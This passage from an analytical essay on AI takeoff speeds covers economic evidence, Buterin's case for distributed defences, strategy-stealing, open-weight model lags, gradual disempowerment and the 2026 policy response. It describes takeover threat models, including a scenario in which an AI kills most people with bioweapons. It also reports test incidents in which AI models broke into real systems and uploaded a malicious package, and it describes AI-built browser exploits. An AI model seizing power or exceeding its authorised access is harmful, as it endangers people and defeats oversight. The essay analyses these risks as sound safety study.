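This test compared AI with one human method on one task, so it can't show how often AI would succeed across the field. It also tested models working alone, while METR studied a company whose researchers direct AI, including unreleased models. The two findings are compatible because AI can speed up research a great deal by coding and running experiments, even if people still have to choose the question and catch misleading results. By the bottleneck rule, a laboratory in that position gets a useful but limited gain, which will grow quickly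 if AI learns to do those tasks too.

### The economy so far

In Christiano's test, the sign of slow takeoff is a four-year doubling of world output, which requires growth of 19 per cent a year. Growth in December 2026 is far below that, so no such doubling is under way.

The economist Jason Furman used a US Federal Reserve model to estimate that building data centres has so far raised American output by about 0.3 per cent. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year adds that much in about five weeks. The effect is small because the United States imports most of the equipment. The accompanying stock market boom has encouraged people to spend more, which brings the total increase in output to about 0.6 per cent. In *What If?*, a page of simulations, Furman warns that this model tends to show small effects and can understate them.

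The estimate only partly measures what Christiano had in mind. Imported chips add to output in the countries that make them, so the effect on the world could be larger than the effect on the United States. More importantly, Furman measured what people spend because of AI, whereas Christiano was thinking of what AI would help to produce. Building a data centre raises output even if nobody ever uses it. Furman's figures leave out productivity gains, which Furman thinks are beginning but calls "debatable and not large".

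Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that AI companies had grown extremely fast and firms were adopting AI quickly, but most firms used it little or not at all. The effect on national productivity appeared small, and they thought the recent rise in productivity probably had older causes. They did most of this work in June, before the summer's mathematics results and the autumn's models, though the economy is unlikely to have changed much in a few months.

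These figures do not yet decide the test. The four-year doubling could begin in 2027 and still come first if output does not double within a single year until after 2030. But a slow takeoff in this sense is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's dates. If superintelligence arrived in 2028 and doubled the economy in 2029, there would be no time for a four-year doubling beforehand. Anyone who accepts those dates has to expect either a fast takeoff or a long delay between superintelligence and its effect on output.

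### Ability without output

In *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that economic output is the wrong thing to watch. He cared about the point of no return, after which people can do little to change how AI turns out. That point could come before growth accelerates. For example, a company might develop AI that can outmanoeuvre governments while it still uses most of its computers for research, and output statistics would show nothing unusual.

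This is a strong argument against treating ordinary growth as reassuring. It also makes his own forecasts harder to refute, because he expects no early effect on output, so the absence of one can't count against them. He needs another measure that could prove him wrong, and the speed of AI research is a good candidate. Sarma and colleagues call it the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability. But it is much harder for outsiders to see than output, because AI companies hold the best evidence.

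Luuk's simulations suggest one reason why output may not rise in proportion to ability. An agent with *β* = 0.9 finished a search in a digital setting 8.6 times as fast as one with *β* = 0.1, but only 2.8 times as fast when a tenth of the steps required slow authorisation. When each test took a hundred times as long, even a perfect agent needed about 95 times as long to finish. AI research has some slow experiments, but far fewer than medicine or construction, so AI could transform its own field well before it has much effect on most others.

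The gap between what AI can do and what it adds to output is evidence against the economic part of Christiano's forecast, at least if AGI is only a few years away. It fits Yudkowsky's expectation that growth would stay ordinary until very late, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view equally well, because they expect organisations to take decades to adapt. We can't decide between these two views from output alone, though Yudkowsky predicts a catastrophe and Narayanan and Kapoor predict a long period of adjustment.

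Evidence from the laboratories suggests that weaker AI is speeding up the work on stronger AI, as Christiano expected, so research will probably already be faster than unaided people could manage when the last steps before AGI begin. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's role in research to grow gradually, which is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that the pace doubled in about a year. If the pace doubles again in 2027 while economic output still grows at about 3 per cent, they will have been right about the economy but wrong about the laboratories. If the pace levels off because people still have to choose the experiments and check the results, the bottleneck rule will have been a better guide than the forecasts of 2027.

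## What existing systems do to human control

If the pace of AI research keeps doubling, one laboratory could get far ahead of the others within months. That laboratory, or an AI system it had lost control of, could then dominate everyone else, depending partly on what tools the others already have. Optimists hope that rivals, governments and the public will have AI nearly as good as the leader's, so that nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage. A less familiar worry is that the spread of such AI will weaken people's control over their own institutions before AGI arrives.

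### When both sides have powerful AI

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the optimistic case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was replying to one ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI system named Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray, and most people die within hours. Buterin accepted this timetable for the sake of argument, although he expected slower progress. He objected that the leading AI gains godlike powers in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Medicine in the scenario can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, and people who can do that should also be much better at stopping an epidemic.

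He estimated that better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might cut the transmission of airborne diseases to a quarter. Sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it to a third, and a modest boost to the immune system might divide it by another 1.5. If the three work independently, transmission falls by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population with no immunity, so that number would drop to about 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. These estimates are guesses, but the argument holds even if people wouldn't win outright. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

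Buterin named three conditions for such defences to work. First, local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control them all. Second, the leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. Third, it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thought the first condition could go either way, depending on whether governments choose locally developed systems or all rely on one supplier.

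He was more hopeful than most experts about hacking. An AI that finds software faults gives attackers an advantage if only they have it, but if developers have it too, they can find the faults before release. He wanted people to have personal AI that is loyal to them and checks what they read, to protect them from persuasion. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI that is only slightly weaker. If there were no time to equip everyone, equipping politicians, civil servants and key programmers might be enough.

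Buterin still favoured slowing the development of superintelligence. But he opposed helping one well-meaning laboratory win the race, because if its AI were misaligned, nobody else would have the means to resist it.

### Copying the AI's strategy

In 2019 Christiano described a more general form of this hope, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could copy it, and an extra mark on the board never hurts. The assumption is that whatever a misaligned AI might do to gain influence over the long-term future, people with similar resources could also do with their own AI.

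Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's wealth and invests it in chips and robots. People can make the same investments with the other 99 per cent. If both fortunes grow tenfold, the AI still has 1 per cent.

Strategy-stealing only works if people's AI is as effective as the misaligned AI and reliably acts for them. If the misaligned AI's wealth grows by 30 per cent a year and people's by 20, the AI catches up in about 57 years. If the rates are 100 and 50 per cent, it takes 16. Barak and Edelman thought people could compete using AI that has only short-term goals, but strategy-stealing also requires people's AI to match its rival's long-term plans.

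The assumption also treats the contest as one over shares of a total, and threats can change that. A conflict might give whoever starts it a 60 per cent chance of taking control and a 40 per cent chance of ruining everything. If people rate being in control at 100, surviving without control at 70, and ruin at 0, then starting the conflict is worth 60 to them and waiting for the AI to start it is worth 42. Giving in is worth 70, which is their best option. An AI that rates control at 100 and everything else at 0 would rather fight than give in, so only the AI can make a credible threat, even though both sides have the same weapon.

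People might not try to copy the strategy. Christiano worried that some would hand their resources to a misaligned AI because they thought it was a good idea at the time.

A small gap in power between AIs that does little harm in ordinary times could be decisive during a fast takeoff. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth itself speeds up, a small lead widens. When power doubles once a year, a three-month lead makes an AI about 19 per cent stronger than its rival. When power doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as strong.

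### Late, untrustworthy or too similar

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed with Buterin that building a single dominant AI is dangerous, and that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could foil any particular attack. But he replied that in the ending Buterin criticised, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone until it is too late, so there are no loyal personal assistants to hand out.

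Kokotajlo also thinks attack generally beats defence with AI. Buterin wanted to make potential victims harder to hurt rather than hunt down every attacker, and Kokotajlo answered that victims can't always be protected this way. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armour. For the same reason, he thinks the most powerful AI at any given time has to be trustworthy, even if some weaker ones are not.

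Kokotajlo feared that a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would still need an AI that people could trust. He expected the work of making an AI trustworthy to set a careful company back by more than three months.

In the discussion that Kokotajlo opened, Davidson replied that taking over the world and building broad physical defences would both take years, so a defender six months behind should be fine. This argument is persuasive for an attack that needs factories and armies of robots, which rivals could see and match, but less so for an engineered virus, because releasing one could take days and fitting ventilation to every school and office would take years.

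Another reader doubted that competition would produce AI systems different enough to check one another. Even hundreds of leading companies would all train AI with similar methods on similar data, so adding more companies would not correct a shared flaw. If the defenders' AI shares the attacker's aims, it could fail to produce the defence people need, or produce a poor one.

Several misaligned AIs might also join forces and share what they gained. One participant suggested that one of these AIs could do better by siding with people against the others in exchange for most of the future's resources. Another pointed out that people could not make the AI keep the bargain once it no longer needed them. The hopeful case therefore depends less on the number of powerful AI systems than on whether at least one is both trustworthy and nearly as strong as the leader.

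### How evenly AI has spread

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a good test of how widely powerful AI is available, because a developer can't take back copies that people already have. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how much earlier a public closed model had first matched each leading open model's score on one general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

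The lag varies with the date and the test. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of its own estimates, including one for hacking and other cybersecurity skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the same skills separately. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 tests and distinguished those with public questions from those with private ones.

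| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best American open model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
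| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private questions suggests that public scores overstate how capable open models are, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Even so, the lag is months rather than years, which is much closer to Buterin's world than to one where a single actor has all the powerful AI. AISI also found that the gap in cybersecurity, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed.

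Defenders can use closed models as well as open ones, since anyone can pay for access to the best public closed models. But a company can withdraw a closed model from a customer or a country, and a town that wanted to protect itself against Anthropic's AI would get little reassurance from renting that same AI. Chips also matter, because a group that can run a million copies of a model is stronger than one that can run only a thousand copies of the same model.

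All these estimates compare open models with what the public can use, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The best evidence on this point is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that draws on more than two dozen sources. The sources said Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely.

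The sources are anonymous and give no figure for the gap, but some of the results are public. The model that helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis was an unreleased version of Claude. If a laboratory's private model were four months ahead of its public one, an open model three months behind the public frontier would be seven months behind the laboratory. Kokotajlo thought a smaller lead than that was too large to overcome. Both companies appear to have such models, so neither leads alone, but almost everyone else is further behind than the public scores show.

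The gap between the AI systems companies have and those the public can use may grow. According to Mills, people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and perhaps offer the public only products for particular fields such as science or business. Withholding the models could prevent some accidents and misuse, but it would also create the situation Buterin warned against, where a few organisations have a large lead and nobody else has a comparable general system.

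### What the spread gives to attackers

Attackers can use the same models that help defenders. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a leading open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and on biology with possible military uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned organisations that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from attackers. If so, withholding a dangerous closed model gives defenders a few months, which they need to use to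 prepare.

An experiment that Epoch AI published in October shows how attackers can exploit a software flaw even after defenders have found it. Firefox is open-source, so its developers publish the code of a security fix before most users receive the update. The researchers gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newer open model. It worked out what each fix was for and built attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

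Buterin could still be right that defence will win in the long run, because developers who find every fault before release never have to publish a fix. Until developers can do that, defenders' chances depend as much on how quickly organisations act as on whether they have good AI. The defenders' weakness was the time it took to deliver an update, and better AI for finding faults won't shorten that.

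### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose control without an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if no AI seeks power and every system does what its owner asks.

Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. One reason is that people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these institutions can't function without human work and cooperation. A government that taxes wages gains from having healthy, well-educated citizens. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks, who may leak a document or quietly ignore a cruel rule.

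AI that does this work better and more cheaply removes the dependence. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of national income, roughly their share in the United States for over a century, and the government taxes all income at the same rate. Workers then provide 60 per cent of its revenue. If AI makes the economy six times as large while the wage share falls to 10 per cent, workers earn as much in total as before, but the government collects six times as much revenue and gets only a tenth of it from them.

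Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments live on oil or other rents. These governments have less need to tax their citizens, and citizens who pay little tax tend to be less involved in politics. The governments can also use their income to keep the army and the elite loyal. But even these states need people to staff their security forces, and AI could remove that need too.

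Competition makes it hard for firms and countries to refuse automation. A country that keeps human officers in every role may fear a rival that replaces its officers with AI. Expecting automation can also make it happen sooner. If a student thinks AI will soon do bookkeeping, she has little reason to train as a bookkeeper, and employers who then can't find one will turn to AI.

Culture also depends on people. In the past, an ideology that did its followers too much harm tended to disappear with them. If AI systems create, spread and consume much of a culture, harmful ideas can survive without healthy human followers.

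These institutions may not keep one another in check. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies made rich by AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion. People might still live comfortably while having little say in decisions, but in the worst case AI would outbid them for land and energy, and they would struggle to meet basic needs.

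There may be little warning. In a simplified model that the paper reproduces, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones. Workers would be doing well while they still had the bargaining power to object.

### Who would lose power

Governments have restricted inventions in the past because they needed people's consent. When an engineer offered the Roman emperor Vespasian a cheap way to move heavy columns, Vespasian paid him but refused to use the invention, saying that he had to let the poor earn their food. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) recounts this story and presents a mathematical model of what a government might do when it no longer wants to refuse such inventions.

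In the model, firms replace workers with machines, which increases the share of income that goes to owners and makes a successful revolt more likely. A government that acts for the owners can limit automation, share some of the income or repress the workers. Repression costs a fixed share of output, whereas the income the government has to share rises with automation. If repression costs 8 per cent of output, for example, the government would share income when 5 per cent was enough to keep the peace, but would switch to repression if it had to share 12 per cent. In the long run, the model ends in repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. If the country starts as a democracy, growing automation eventually leads the owners to back a coup.

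This result is theoretical, and the historical cases in the paper are mixed. When Mexican miners feared that machines would replace them, the state responded with force. In the American coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, the authorities compensated the miners. Still, the model supports the reasoning about consent. If AI makes surveillance and policing cheaper, repression becomes attractive earlier.

In response to Kulveit and colleagues, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power may pass to a small number of officials, executives and owners once citizens' labour has lost its value. But it finds little argument that those people would lose power too, unless their AI was misaligned. That seems right about the leaders of the strongest countries and companies, at least at first. Competition could still force them to delegate more and more, until they approve decisions they don't understand.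 For the other eight billion people, the difference between losing power to AI and losing it to the few people who own AI may matter less.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI technology advances without interruption while people lose their influence. But mass unemployment might cause unrest or political change that halts that advance. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a revolt can succeed, so disempowerment need not become complete.

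Gradual disempowerment has hardly begun in the economy so far, since Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms in 2026 used AI little or not at all. If takeoff lasts only a year or two, armies and tax offices will still be full of people when superintelligence arrives, and a sudden loss of control will be the more pressing danger. Gradual disempowerment is a greater threat in the slower world that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, where each step toward it looks like an ordinary improvement.

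Addressing one of the two worries can also make the other worse. Buterin wanted countries to deploy AI defences quickly and in many places at once. A city that does this by replacing its police with machines may be safer from Consensus-1 but less dependent on its citizens' cooperation.

### Alarm and response in 2026

Both dangers are smaller if governments act early. Christiano's forecast gives some reason to expect that they will, because governments would be unlikely to overlook stronger AI after weaker AI had already changed everything. Yudkowsky doubts that alarm leads to useful action. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, he pointed out that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He also asked why nobody had built an AI to help people who had developed delusions while talking to chatbots.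 If defence naturally kept ahead of harm, he argued, that tool should have existed first.

Covid is an imperfect test because scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, and people who think it didn't see less reason to close laboratories. The cause of the AI incidents of 2026 is much clearer. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions, but judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were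 real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

CNN reported a similar incident in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported another in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Counting OpenAI's escapes earlier in the summer, models from four rival companies had entered systems they should not have. Careless testing was part of the cause, but the pattern supports the fear that AI from different companies may fail in similar ways.

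The political response came two months after Anthropic's first disclosure. On 29 September, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before anyone has decided what they should check. The six companies do not include Moonshot or Amazon, which made the two leading open models.

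On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

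Members of Congress have proposed three stronger measures, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Measure | What it would do | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Safety teams, outside auditors, minimum internal standards | In progress, voluntary |
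| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | Signed, no deadlines |
| FRONTIER Act | New regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for some unintended harm by AI, possible limits on how fast abilities grow | Discussion draft |

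The alarm fits Christiano's picture, but what governments have done about it so far fits Yudkowsky's. None of these measures yet puts a legal duty on an AI company. Breaking a promise made in the Accord may embarrass a company and annoy the president, whereas ignoring the MONITOR Act, if it passes, would be illegal. But by December only four months had passed since the first disclosure, and Congress rarely passes a major law that quickly. Yudkowsky's view would look much stronger if the bills had still not passed after another year of incidents.

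The proposals may also miss the most important systems. A rule about releasing models doesn't restrict one that a company uses only internally, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers before then, in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.
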